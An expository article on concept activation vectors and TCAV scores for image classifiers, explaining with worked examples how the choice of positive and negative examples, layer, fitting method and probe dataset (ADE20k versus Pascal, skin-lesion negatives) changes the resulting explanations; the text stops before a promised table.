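# How concept-based explanations depend on the definition and granularity of a concept and on what the user means by it

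## How a set of examples becomes a concept and an explanation

Concept-based explanations use familiar words to describe what a neural network responds to. A network that classifies photographs works on pixel values and long lists of internal numbers, which are hard for a person to interpret. Many explanation methods also present their results as pixels or internal numbers. A saliency map, for example, marks the pixels to which the output for one image is most sensitive. The viewer can see where in the image something matters but has to guess what it is. A concept-based explanation names a property, such as "striped" or "irregular vessels", and gives some measure of how that property relates to the output.

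The word "concept" is used loosely in this literature. The survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) repeats an earlier definition broad enough to include colours, objects and ideas. It distinguishes between attributes that people define, such as "striped", clusters that a network forms by itself, typical training examples, and fragments of text. A network has no built-in entry for a word like "striped", so someone has to supply a measurable stand-in for it, usually a set of examples. A different set can yield a different explanation of the same model for the same word, and whether that explanation is useful depends on what the person asking meant by the word.

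### From photographs to a score

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), the method on which much later work builds. TCAV works on an ordinary network after training and leaves it unchanged, whereas a concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts first and derives its answer from them. In the paper's running example, TCAV measures how sensitive an image classifier's "zebra" output is to stripes, even though nobody trained the classifier to report stripes.

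The user first gathers a positive set of images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a negative set of images that do not. In the original method, the negative set is a batch of random pictures. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) calls the two sets together the probe dataset. The images need not be numerous or come from the model's training data. For one test, Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept from a search engine.

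The user then picks one layer of the network and runs both sets through it. For each image, the layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number. If the layer separates striped images from the rest, the two sets form separate clouds of points, and some direction leads from the negative cloud to the positive one. A direction that represents a concept is called a concept vector, and one found by separating a positive set from a negative set is called a concept activation vector (CAV).

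Zebras enter only now. Let a(x) be the activations of image x at the chosen layer, let h be the function by which the remaining layers turn activations into the zebra output, and let v be the CAV, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity of the zebra output to the concept, for that one image, is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(a(x) + εv) − h(a(x))] / ε = ∇h(a(x)) · v

where the gradient ∇h lists the rates at which the output changes with each activation. S(x) is positive if a small step along v raises the zebra output. The TCAV score collects the signs over the set X of all images of the class:

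TCAV score = (number of x in X with S(x) > 0) / (number of x in X)

A score of 0.9 means that a small step in the "striped" direction raises the zebra output for nine tenths of the zebra photographs, not that stripes account for nine tenths of the decision. Because only the sign of each derivative counts, a class that depends heavily on stripes can receive the same score as one that barely depends on them. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) add in *α-TCAV* that tiny fluctuations in the vector can flip the sign of a derivative near zero. When the true influence is zero, adding examples stabilizes the vector but leaves the sign random. They propose replacing the sign with a graded value, so that a derivative near zero counts as roughly one half.

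Any two sets of images yield a CAV, even two random batches, so the score needs a baseline. Kim and colleagues repeat the calculation, typically 500 times, with a fresh random batch as the negative set each time. They keep the result only if a t-test rejects the hypothesis that the average score is 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues fit 30 CAVs per concept and compare their scores with those of random CAVs, fitted to separate one random batch from another. The random scores average close to 0.5 in most cases. In one layer of GoogLeNet, a widely used image classifier, "dotted" got a high score for zebras but failed the t-test.

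The test guards against a lucky draw of random batches. If the batches all come from a pool that consists mostly of landscapes and rooms, all 500 repetitions reproduce the same contrast and the result looks very stable. The zebra result also depends on a particular contrast, because Kim and colleagues used a "relative CAV", with "dotted" and "meshed" pictures as the negative set for "striped". The method's best-known finding is therefore about stripes as opposed to other textures, which is narrower than stripes as opposed to anything at all.

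### Two ways to fit the direction

The simplest way to get from one cloud to the other is to subtract their centres. With μ⁺ for the average activations of the positive set and μ⁻ for those of the negative set,

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Kim and colleagues train a linear classifier instead. It finds the flat boundary that best separates the two clouds, and the CAV is the direction perpendicular to that boundary. In the simplest case both clouds have the same shape, which a covariance matrix Σ records: how widely each activation varies, and which ones vary together. The perpendicular is then

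v = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

before scaling. The inverse covariance Σ⁻¹ shrinks the difference along directions in which the examples scatter widely and stretches it where they scatter little. That is sensible for sorting examples into two piles. It is less obviously sensible for finding out where in the layer "striped" lies. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, describe both constructions under the same name, and a reader who meets a "CAV" in a paper cannot assume one or the other.

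The two are closely related, as Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, work out for ridge regression, a linear classifier with a penalty λ on large weights. With positive and negative sets of equal size, its direction is proportional to

(M + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where M is a matrix of average products of the activations, a near relative of the covariance, and I is the identity matrix. As λ grows, λI swamps M and only the difference of means is left. So the strength of the penalty, which a user may well leave at its default, decides how far the CAV departs from the line between the two centres.

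In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared the difference of means with the classifier's direction on data into which they had built the concepts themselves. They stamped a timestamp on 1 per cent of the melanoma pictures in a skin-lesion dataset, brightened a fifth of the hand X-rays from one age group, and generated synthetic birds whose class depended on a single body part. Because they could produce an image with and without the concept, they could measure how the activations shift when it appears. In all 13 convolutional layers of the image network VGG16, the difference of means was closer to that shift than the classifier's direction was, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The shift is itself a difference of activations, which presumably favours the difference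 of means somewhat. The classifier's direction was better at separating examples with the concept from those without it, as measured by the AUC, the probability that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a layer has two activations, the first of which rises with stripes and the second with the presence of an animal. The activations average (2, 2) for striped animals, (0, 2) for plain animals and (0, 0) for random scenes. A user wants to know how "striped" affects the output for the class "horse", which the rest of the network computes as −1 times the first activation plus 3 times the second. The output therefore rises with the presence of an animal and falls with stripes, roughly as it should for a horse detector. Its gradient with respect to the activations is (−1, 3) for every image.

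When the positive set is striped animals and the negative set is random scenes, the difference of means is (2, 2), which scaled to length 1 is (1, 1)/√2. The derivative along this direction is (−1 + 3)/√2 = +1.41 for every horse picture, so the TCAV score is 1, and the user concludes that stripes push the model towards "horse".

If plain animals replace the random scenes, the difference becomes (2, 0), the direction (1, 0) and the derivative −1. The TCAV score is 0, and stripes now count against "horse", even though the model, the layer and the striped pictures are the same. The old and new directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71, so they are 45 degrees apart.

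Both calculations are correct. The horse output is 0 for the average random scene, 4 for the average striped animal and 6 for the average plain animal, so it rises when we go from scenery to striped animals and falls when we go from plain animals to striped ones. But a user who typed "striped" and wanted to know about stripes gets the right answer only from the contrast with plain animals.

Other choices can flip the score too:

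| Positive set | Negative set | Fitting method | Direction | Derivative | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped animals | Random scenes | Difference of means | (0.71, 0.71) | +1.41 | 1 |
| Striped animals | Plain animals | Difference of means | (1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| Striped animals | Random scenes | Linear classifier | (0.97, 0.24) | −0.24 | 0 |
| Striped cloth | Random scenes | Difference of means | (1, 0) | −1 | 0 |

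For the classifier, suppose that both sets have a variance of 1 along the stripe axis and 4 along the animal axis, with no correlation. The inverse covariance turns the difference (2, 2) into (2, 0.5), which changes the sign even though the new vector has a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the old one. For the cloth, suppose that the average is (2, 0), with stripes and no animal. If the user mixes striped cloth and striped animals in one positive set, and again uses random scenes as negatives and the difference of means, the score is 1 if animals make up more than a third of the mixture and 0 if they make up less.

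The scores are exactly 1 or 0 because the output is linear. When the network is linear after a layer, the gradient at that layer is the same for every image, so either all the images count toward the score or none do. Nicolson and colleagues avoid such layers for this reason. Earlier in a network, the gradient varies from image to image and the score can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The significance test would not have helped the user here. Random directions would score 1 about half the time and 0 the other half, while new batches of random scenes would keep giving a score of 1, so the wrong answer would appear significant.

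### The choices behind one word

A TCAV user chooses at least the positive examples, the negative examples, the breadth of the concept, the layer and the fitting method. A user who takes a ready-made collection of textures and a default classifier makes most of these choices without noticing.

Breadth, or granularity, is how general or specific the concept is, as in "sport", "cycling" and "track cycling". The positive set determines it even if the user doesn't think about it, as with the mixture of cloth and animals. *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval* (Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants to explore "house", which can mean a building, a television drama, a style of dance music or a chamber of the United States Congress. A user who means the building must still choose between "house", the broader "building" and the narrower "cottage"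 or "tree house". User intent is what the person means by the word and hopes to learn from the explanation. The right set of examples depends on that intent, not on anything in the network.

Negative examples get less thought than positive ones, perhaps because they seem to be background. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues call the choice of negative data "rather arbitrary" and note that the concept vector can depend on it strongly. As a worst case, they show an attack that alters the vector to push the TCAV scores of chosen classes towards 0 or 1. The attack works directly on activations, and they do not show that anyone could carry it out by choosing photographs.

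The choice of layer can change the conclusion even when the images stay the same. Nicolson and colleagues fitted "striped" vectors in several layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier. In every layer they tried, the vectors distinguished striped pictures from random ones with over 96 per cent accuracy. In a layer near the output, the TCAV scores indicated that stripes raise the outputs for "tiger" and "leopard", but in earlier layers the same classes appeared insensitive to stripes. For 14 per cent of the pairings of six classes with 16 concepts, the measured influence was positive in some layers and negative in others, with at least a quarter of the layers in the minority. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that different layers represent different aspects of a concept, and recommend testing several.

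### Detecting, meaning and using

It helps to separate three questions about a concept vector: whether it detects its examples, whether it represents what the user means, and whether the model uses it. Schnoor, Said and colleagues distinguish whether a network encodes a concept from whether it uses the concept for its prediction, and Nicolson and colleagues make much the same distinction. The question of meaning is easier to overlook because, once the positive set has a label, the vector's meaning seems settled.

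The user can easily check whether the vector detects its examples by holding back some of the probe dataset and counting how often the vector puts those images on the correct side of the boundary. Nicolson and colleagues report that the classifiers are typically 80 to 95 per cent accurate. High accuracy shows that the layer carries information that separates these two sets. In the invented example, both versions of "striped" pass this test easily. Striped animals project to 2.83 on the first vector and random scenes to 0. On the second vector, the averages are 2 for striped animals and 0 for plain ones.

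This kind of accuracy doesn't establish what the vector means. Nicolson and colleagues observe that naming a vector after its probe dataset assumes that the name describes it completely and accurately. A vector labeled "striped" may also respond to red, which they call entanglement. Pictures from outside the probe dataset can reveal this. Plain animals and striped cloth both project to 1.41 on the vector (1, 1)/√2, so the projection doesn't distinguish a plain horse from a striped scarf. Kim and colleagues ran this sort of check on real vectors by sorting pictures by their similarity to a CAV. With a "CEO" vector, the top three pictures of stripes were pinstripes, and a "model women" vector ranked neckties worn by women first. Someone who wants to know which visual habits photographs of CEOs share may be looking for exactly this kind of result, but it is a warning to anyone who takes the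 vector to represent executive rank.

The directional derivative is meant to show whether a network uses a concept, and Kim and colleagues tested it where they knew roughly what the answer should be. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of the data in which the captions were wrong at different rates. They then measured accuracy on pictures without captions, which should fall if a network relies on the captions. The TCAV scores agreed with these results. For cabs, accuracy without captions and the score for the picture concept were both high, while for cucumbers both rose as the captions became less reliable. Fifty people who used saliency maps to judge which concept was more important were right 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

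This is decent evidence that the score can track what a model uses, though it comes from a few small networks and from concepts that were easy to define. The experimenters had made the captions and could isolate them by shuffling the other pixels, so there was little doubt about what "caption" meant. The meaning of "striped" is less clear when its vector is fitted to striped animals and random scenes. The derivative along that vector correctly measures the model's sensitivity to a blend of stripes and animals, but the user reads it as sensitivity to stripes.

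## One scene classifier explained with two image datasets

The invented horse detector shows that changing the examples can reverse an explanation, but not how much a real network's explanation changes when one respectable collection of photographs replaces another. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* by explaining the same network twice, each time with a different probe dataset. To their knowledge, nobody had studied the effect of the probe dataset before.

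The network is a ResNet18, a small image classifier trained on the Places365 photographs to assign a picture to one of 365 scenes, such as "bedroom" or "corn field". The two probe datasets are ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. People have labelled objects and their parts in both. Both belong to Broden, the collection that researchers most often use as a probe dataset, so one could easily pick either without expecting the choice to matter.

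### Three methods, two sets of photographs

The simplest of the methods never looks inside the network. For each scene, it fits a score

s = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

where cⱼ is 1 if the picture contains object j and 0 if it does not. A high score predicts that the network will choose this scene. A penalty on the weights sets many of them to zero, and the objects with the largest remaining weights make up the explanation. Here are five of the ten randomly chosen scenes for which Ramaswamy and colleagues print the results:

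| Scene | Explanation from ADE20k | Explanation from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |
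| Hardware store | shelf, merchandise, pallet, videos, box | rope, shelves, box, bottle, pole |

The two lists share exactly one word in eight of the ten scenes and none in the other two, the hockey arena and the legislative chamber. The regression only describes which labelled objects accompany the network's answer in one dataset, so "plaything, road" may not be the mistake it appears to be. Pascal probably contains hardly any hockey arenas. If so, the explanation describes the pictures that the network mistook for one.

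NetDissect, an older method, explains single neurons. It marks the regions of each picture where a neuron is most active and compares them with outlines people have drawn around objects. The neuron gets the label with the largest overlap, measured as the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. A score above 0.04 counts as a match. In the last layer before the output, 123 neurons had a match in both datasets. The main text reports that 60 of them got very different labels, while the appendix gives 69. For example, neuron 239 is labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Both totals depend on someone's judgement of what "very different" means. "Runway" and "airplane" were counted as similar, but "car" and "bus" were not.

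For the third comparison, Ramaswamy and colleagues used logistic regression to fit CAVs in the same layer for 32 concepts that appear in more than 1 per cent of the images. The vectors detect their concepts well, with an average AUC of 0.92 in ADE20k and 0.88 in Pascal. But the two datasets' vectors for the same word are almost perpendicular, with an average angle of about 85 degrees between them. Their cosine similarity ranges from −0.024 for "rock" to 0.267 for "ceiling". The text gives the average as 0.078, while the accompanying table gives 0.087. The supplement to the published version, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), lists all 32 values, which have a mean of 0.0875 and a median of 0.078, so the text probably gives the median by mistake.

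### Words, frequencies and pictures

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the different distributions of the two datasets are responsible. The distributions differ in several ways, which they did not vary separately and which matter to different degrees for the three methods.

Some of the disagreement is about vocabulary. Five neurons are "plant" neurons in ADE20k and "potted plant" neurons in Pascal, and three are "sea" neurons in ADE20k and "water" neurons in Pascal. These labels differ in granularity, with Pascal narrower for plants and broader for the sea, and Ramaswamy and colleagues sensibly count these cases as agreement. In the hardware store, "shelf" and "shelves" are the singular and plural of the same word. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that probing can find only concepts that people have defined precisely enough to build good data for them.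 Both teams of labellers did this, but they defined their concepts differently.

Differences in label names also weaken one of the paper's checks. A neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so "pool table" and "horse" could both be correct. To rule this out, Ramaswamy and colleagues looked up each neuron's score in one dataset for the label it got from the other. Only 7 of the 69 neurons exceed the threshold for both labels. But all nine neurons that switch to "bus" in Pascal score exactly 0 for "bus" in ADE20k. ADE20k calls that vehicle "autobus", so the zeros most likely mean that it has no "bus" label. The names don't explain the whole difference, though. Neuron 257 scores 0.279 for "bus" in Pascal, while its top label in ADE20k is "tent", at 0.042, so "autobus" must have scored lower than that.

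The datasets also differ in how often objects appear. Dogs are in 12.0 per cent of Pascal images and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k images, or roughly 1,200 pictures against 100. In the regression, a concept must improve the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty on its weight, which is difficult for an object that rarely appears. This may be why "dog" helps to explain corn fields only in Pascal. NetDissect also puts rare objects at a disadvantage. If a neuron is active over 1 per cent of the total picture area and pool tables cover 0.01 per cent, the overlap can't exceed 0.01, even if the neuron responds to every pool table. None of the seven neurons labelled "pool table" with ADE20k scores above 0.006 for that concept in Pascal.

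Frequency is a poorer explanation for the CAVs. The formula Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻) contains no frequencies, so in the simple case it describes, doubling the number of chairs of the same kind would move the classifier's threshold but not change its direction. Ramaswamy and colleagues give "dog" and "chair" as examples of unequal frequencies, but "dog" is not among the 32 concepts. "Chair" appears in 16.7 per cent of ADE20k images and 13.5 per cent of Pascal images. The gap is small, yet the two "chair" vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.034.

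The remaining difference is in the content of the pictures. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed and little else, whereas ADE20k's show the whole room. Pascal's tree farms also have people in them, unlike ADE20k's. The positive set for "bed" therefore contains more sleeping cats in Pascal and more wardrobes in ADE20k. The negative set differs too, because it consists of every picture in the dataset without the label. The content of the pictures thus affects both averages and the covariance, which are the only terms in the formula. It is the most plausible main cause of the difference between the CAVs, though a direct test would have to merge the labels and equalize the frequencies first.

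### Two good detectors at right angles

It may seem odd that two vectors can both detect bags and have almost nothing in common. In a layer with hundreds of activations, this is quite easy to arrange. Suppose that 100 activations vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the presence of a bag raises the average of every one by 0.4. A single activation is a poor detector, with an AUC of 0.61. But the sum of the first 50 rises by 50 × 0.4 = 20, while its standard deviation is √50 ≈ 7.07. Pictures with and without bags therefore lie 2.83 standard deviations apart. For normally distributed values, this gives

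AUC = Φ(2.83/√2) = Φ(2) = 0.977

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The sum of the last 50 activations does exactly as well. As vectors, the two detectors are (1, …, 1, 0, …, 0) and (0, …, 0, 1, …, 1). They have no non-zero entry in common, so their cosine similarity is 0.

With enough data, a classifier would use all 100 activations and reach an AUC of 0.998, so something must make the two vectors differ. The datasets may contain different kinds of bag. If one has handbags, which shift only the first 50 activations, and the other has suitcases, which shift only the last 50, then the word "bag" covers two sub-concepts and each detector is useless on the other dataset.

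The two datasets may also show similar bags in different surroundings. Suppose every bag shifts all 100 activations, but the surroundings make the last 50 vary with a standard deviation of 10 in one dataset, and the first 50 in the other. The inverse covariance cuts the weight of the noisy activations to a hundredth. The two classifiers then have a cosine similarity of 0.02, and each has an AUC of about 0.98 on its own dataset but 0.58 on the other. A user who instead computed each vector as a difference of means would get exactly the same direction from both datasets and conclude that they agree perfectly about bags.

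Ramaswamy and colleagues report the AUC of each vector only for the dataset it came from, and they use only the classifier's direction. Distinguishing the possibilities would require testing each vector on the other dataset and comparing the differences of means as well.

### What a cosine of 0.09 leaves open

We can't tell from the low similarities whether the explanations changed in the sense of the TCAV score. The paper and its supplement report only cosine similarities and AUCs for the two datasets, not TCAV scores. In the layer used, the output for a scene (before its conversion into a probability) is linear in the activations, so each score would have been 0 or 1, as with the invented horse detector. The score depends only on the sign of w·v, where w holds the scene's weights and v is the concept vector.

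Perpendicular vectors can give the same sign or opposite signs, depending on the weights. If the weights for "airport" are 1 for all 100 activations, both bag detectors get a TCAV score of 1. If the weights are 1 for the first 50 and −1 for the last 50, one detector gets 1 and the other 0. For weights that point in a random direction, two vectors at an angle of 85 degrees give opposite signs in 85/180, or 47 per cent, of cases, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. But a trained network's weights are not random, so the true share could be much smaller.

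A similarity of 0.087 is low compared with 1, but this layer has 512 activations, and the cosine similarity of two random vectors with 512 entries is typically within about 0.044 of zero. Fourteen of the 32 concepts exceed twice that value, when about one would be expected to by chance. So the vectors from ADE20k and Pascal are related, but only weakly.

Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, got nearly the same number and drew the opposite conclusion. Using an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, they fitted vectors for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, to chest X-rays from two collections, NIH and CheXpert. The average cosine similarity between the collections was 0.10, which they consider "very high" for a space with so many dimensions. They also compared vectors from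 different batches of the same collection, which Ramaswamy and colleagues did not do. The similarity was only 0.27 for NIH and 0.22 for CheXpert, so much of the apparent disagreement between the collections was sampling noise. Averaging over several vectors raised the similarity to 0.97 within each collection but only 0.41 between them, so noise does not explain the whole difference.

The ADE20k and Pascal classifiers had thousands of training images rather than 500, so noise presumably matters less for them, but how much less is unknown. Comparing vectors from two halves of ADE20k would have shown this.

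No one seems to have directly repeated the ADE20k and Pascal comparison on a vision model from 2025 or 2026. The nearest studies use different methods and older networks. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) ask whether neuron labels stay the same across probe datasets, but their experiment draws 100 new samples from a single dataset. On a ResNet-50, NetDissect's labels were more stable across these samples than those of a rival method. The test can't detect the problem discussed here, because every new sample of ADE20k has as few dogs as the last. A neuron could be labeled "pool table" in all 100 samples and still be labeled "horse" with Pascal.

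In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted vectors for 148 Broden objects in a ResNet50. For each object, they also fitted a second vector without any pictures of it, using the first vector's false positives as positive examples. For "car", these included roads and buildings without a car. The second vectors still detected the real object with 74 per cent accuracy on average, against 81 per cent for the ordinary ones, and the average cosine similarity between the two was 0.62. An ordinary "car" vector therefore seems to respond in good part to the places where cars are usually found. If that also holds for the scene classifier, the "bag" vectors from ADE20k and Pascal may both be accurate because each picks up the usual surroundings of bags in its own dataset.

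However, the results of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues are somewhat reassuring about TCAV scores. They fitted "dog" vectors by several methods and computed the score for all 1,000 classes of the network. The scores correlated strongly across methods and mostly differed by a small constant, and dog breeds scored clearly higher than the other classes. Different vectors can therefore support much the same explanation, at least when they come from the same pictures.

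### Concepts that are harder to recognize than the scene

Even with a single, well-matched dataset, the choice of concepts is still open to doubt. If we explain "bathroom" by "toilet" and "bathtub", we assume that the network recognizes the fixtures and infers the room from them. This is implausible if bathtubs are harder to recognize than bathrooms.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training a linear classifier for each Broden concept on the activations of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs. They compared the results with the scene classifier's success at recognizing scenes. They measured both by average precision, which is the share of accepted pictures that really show the concept or scene, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Because precision depends on how common a concept or scene is, they normalized all values as if each occurred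 once in 365 pictures. The median was 7.6 per cent for the concepts and 37.5 per cent for the scenes. For a dataset of 200 bird species, normalized to one picture in 200, the median was 2.3 per cent for attributes of the birds and 65.9 per cent for the species.

These figures look incompatible with an AUC of around 0.9 for the 32 concepts above, but the two measures answer different questions. If a detector finds a share t of the positives and wrongly accepts a share f of the negatives, and a share b of all pictures is positive, then

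precision = tb / (tb + f(1 − b))

If a detector has a true positive rate of t = 0.8 and a false positive rate of f = 0.05, its precision is 64 per cent when one picture in ten shows the object, but 4 per cent when one in 365 does. A concept can therefore be "hard to learn" in this sense even when its detector is far better than chance.

The medians don't rule out that each scene's explanation uses the easy concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this with IBD, a method that splits a prediction into contributions from concept vectors plus a remainder. For each of ten random scenes, at least one of the five concepts with the largest contributions was harder to learn than the scene itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3 per cent, above all five of its concepts, which ranged from "toilet" at 39.9 to "screen door" at 9.6. But for "water park", which scored 38.3 per cent, "roller coaster", "hot tub"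 and "playground" were all easier to learn than the scene.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the concepts. A whole network was trained on the scenes, while each concept had only a linear classifier trained on fixed activations, sometimes with little more than ten positive examples. Using activations from a network trained on Places365 made no significant difference. Some concepts may have scored badly because Broden has few pictures of them. A network can also use a weak cue, such as white ceramic, without reliably recognizing toilets, but then "toilet" is the wrong name for the cue, which is roughly what Ramaswamy and colleagues worry about.

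They regard learnability as necessary for a correct explanation but not sufficient. There is good evidence that it is not sufficient. *ICON decomposition* (2026), a paper on auditing networks for shortcuts, cites experiments in which researchers removed a property from a model's activations and the predictions often stayed the same. The claim that learnability is necessary is better treated as a warning. When a concept scores 2 or 3 per cent, a user has reason to suspect that its vector represents something similar instead.

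### Should the probe data match the training data?

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset whose distribution resembles that of the model's training data. They also advise using only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes. After a study with 125 participants, they recommend using fewer than 32 concepts.

To measure the resemblance, they reset the scene classifier's final layer and retrained it on the probe images to reproduce the original predictions. The retrained layer matched those predictions for 75.7 per cent of images with ADE20k and 63.7 per cent with Pascal. The figure was 89.3 per cent with the bird data, where training and probe images come from the same source. They treat these figures as a strict upper bound on how much of the model a probe dataset can explain. That seems too strong, because the original final layer is itself a linear classifier on the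 same activations and reproduces its own predictions perfectly. The new layer is therefore limited by the supply of examples. If they trained on 60 per cent of the images, as in their other experiments, Pascal offered about 17 images per scene and ADE20k about 32. This difference in size may explain some of the gap between 63.7 and 75.7 per cent.

The advice is good for users who want to know what the network relies on in the kind of picture it was built for. Someone who asks why it labels ordinary bedrooms as bedrooms will learn more from pictures of whole rooms than from close-ups of sleeping cats. Matching also guards against explanations like "plaything, road", which describe the network's behaviour on pictures it was never meant to classify.

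A matched probe dataset is less useful when the user wants to separate the concept from what usually appears with it. Training photographs of horses mostly show pastures, and a matched dataset will reproduce that. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing the backgrounds of their test pictures with random images that lacked the object. The ordinary classifiers' accuracy dropped from 83 to 55 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Pasted backgrounds look unnatural, which may account for some of the drop, but hardly all of it. Someone who wants to know whether the network responds to horses or to grass needs pictures of horses on beaches and of pastures without horses, and a faithful sample of the training data contains very few of either.

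Following the advice to match the probe images to the training images can also produce an explanation for the wrong population. A hospital that buys a classifier trained elsewhere wants to know how it behaves on the hospital's own patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues themselves conclude that an explanation holds only for images like those in the probe dataset, so the probe images should match the images the user is asking about, even if those differ from the training images.

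In practice, few people have much choice of dataset, because large datasets with labelled concepts are scarce, as Ramaswamy and colleagues admit. A user limited to Broden can still run the explanation separately on its ADE20k and Pascal parts. If "dog" explains corn fields in one part but not the other, it is worth looking at the pictures before believing either explanation.

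## A melanoma classifier and the choice of images that lack the concept

ADE20k and Pascal differ both in the pictures that show an object and in those that don't, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the negative set. Nicolson and colleagues came closer with a network that diagnoses skin cancer. For each medical concept, they fitted vectors using two kinds of negative pictures. They modelled the experiment on *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which used CAVs. That paper's images are not public, and it is unclear what its negative sets contained.

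Nicolson and colleagues took a ResNet50 already trained to recognize everyday objects and trained it further on ISIC 2019, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, to distinguish melanoma from other lesions. It reached an AUC of 0.91 on the validation pictures. The clinical concepts come from derm7pt, a separate dataset in which experts labelled 12 of them. The experts labelled features such as streaks or vascular structures (blood vessels visible in the lesion) as regular, irregular or absent. Nicolson and colleagues also labelled three confounders, features unrelated to the disease that a network might still use: rulers, dark corners left by a circular aperture, and blacked-out rectangles, which they call dark borders. They used 70 pictures per concept and drew the negatives, pictures that lack the concept, with 30 random seeds, which gave 30 vectors per concept.

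With random pictures as negatives, the classifiers for the medical concepts were 50 to 65 per cent accurate, where guessing would give 50. With pictures labelled "absent" as negatives, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent. The classifiers for the confounders were 80 to 90 per cent accurate, probably because a ruler is easier to detect than an irregular streak.

The gain from "absent" pictures doesn't have to mean that the vectors improved, because the test changed along with the training. If the random pictures are also lesions, as they presumably are, some of them show the concept. Let q be the share that do, and let t and f again be the detector's true and false positive rates. With equal numbers of positives and negatives,

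accuracy = ½ + (1 − q)(t − f)/2

The same detector, with t = 0.70 and f = 0.35, is 67.5 per cent accurate when none of the negatives have the concept, but 62 per cent accurate when 30 per cent of them do.

### Opposites that point the same way

Regular and irregular vessels are opposites, so Nicolson and colleagues expected their vectors to have a negative cosine similarity, or at least a lower one than other pairs. Mutually exclusive colours had behaved this way in their experiments with synthetic images. But with "absent" negatives, vectors with opposite meanings were often the most similar. "Regular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures" and a zero or negative similarity with every other concept.

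Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this happened because the two concepts share a negative set. For a hypothetical example of how it could, suppose a layer has two activations. The first rises with the amount of visible vessels, and the second is positive for regular vessels and negative for irregular ones. Suppose also that the activations average (3, 1) for lesions with regular vessels, (3, −1) for lesions with irregular vessels and (0, 0) for lesions without vessels.

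If the negatives are lesions without vessels, the differences of means are (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine similarity of

(3 × 3 + 1 × (−1)) / (√10 × √10) = 8/10 = 0.8

If the negatives are instead lesions that all have vessels, half of them regular and half irregular, their average is (3, 0). The differences become (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their similarity is −1, although the positive pictures and the network haven't changed. Both positive sets contain vessels, so when the negatives have none, both vectors include the presence of vessels, which outweighs their regularity.

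A dermatologist might reasonably use either set of negatives, depending on the question. With "absent" negatives, the vector for irregular vessels helps to show whether the network treats a lesion with irregular vessels differently from one with no vessels. Mixed negatives help to show whether irregularity affects how the network treats a lesion that has vessels, so they are the ones needed to test whether it has learned the clinical distinction between regular and irregular vessels.

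Random negatives make the comparison less precise, because their average depends on which lesions a clinic photographs. If 30 per cent of the random lesions have vessels, split evenly between the two kinds, the average is (0.9, 0) and the two vectors would still resemble each other, with a similarity of 0.63.

In the real experiment, the pattern disappeared with random negatives, which Nicolson and colleagues take as support for their explanation. This support is weaker than it seems, because classifiers that are 50 to 65 per cent accurate produce vectors that consist largely of noise, which would hide such a pattern even if it were there. However, all the concepts share the random negatives, whereas only the two vessel concepts share the lesions without vessels. This would explain why the pair stood out only when those lesions were the negatives.

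### Plausible scores from doubtful vectors

The TCAV scores did not reveal a problem. The irregular and atypical concepts scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. Many of the medical concepts had consistent scores across layers with either kind of negative set, and the confounders' scores were often not significant. From the scores alone, a user could conclude that the network reasons much like an expert.

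Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that neither group of medical vectors can give meaningful scores. They reject the vectors with random negatives because of their low accuracy, and those with "absent" negatives because the similarities suggest that they don't represent the concepts they are labelled with.

The invented layer shows why a plausible score is such weak evidence here. Consider three networks whose melanoma output rises with the amount of vessels. In addition, one output rises with irregularity, one ignores it, and one rises with regularity, which is medically backwards. Their gradients are (1, −1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The table gives the directional derivatives along vectors of length 1:

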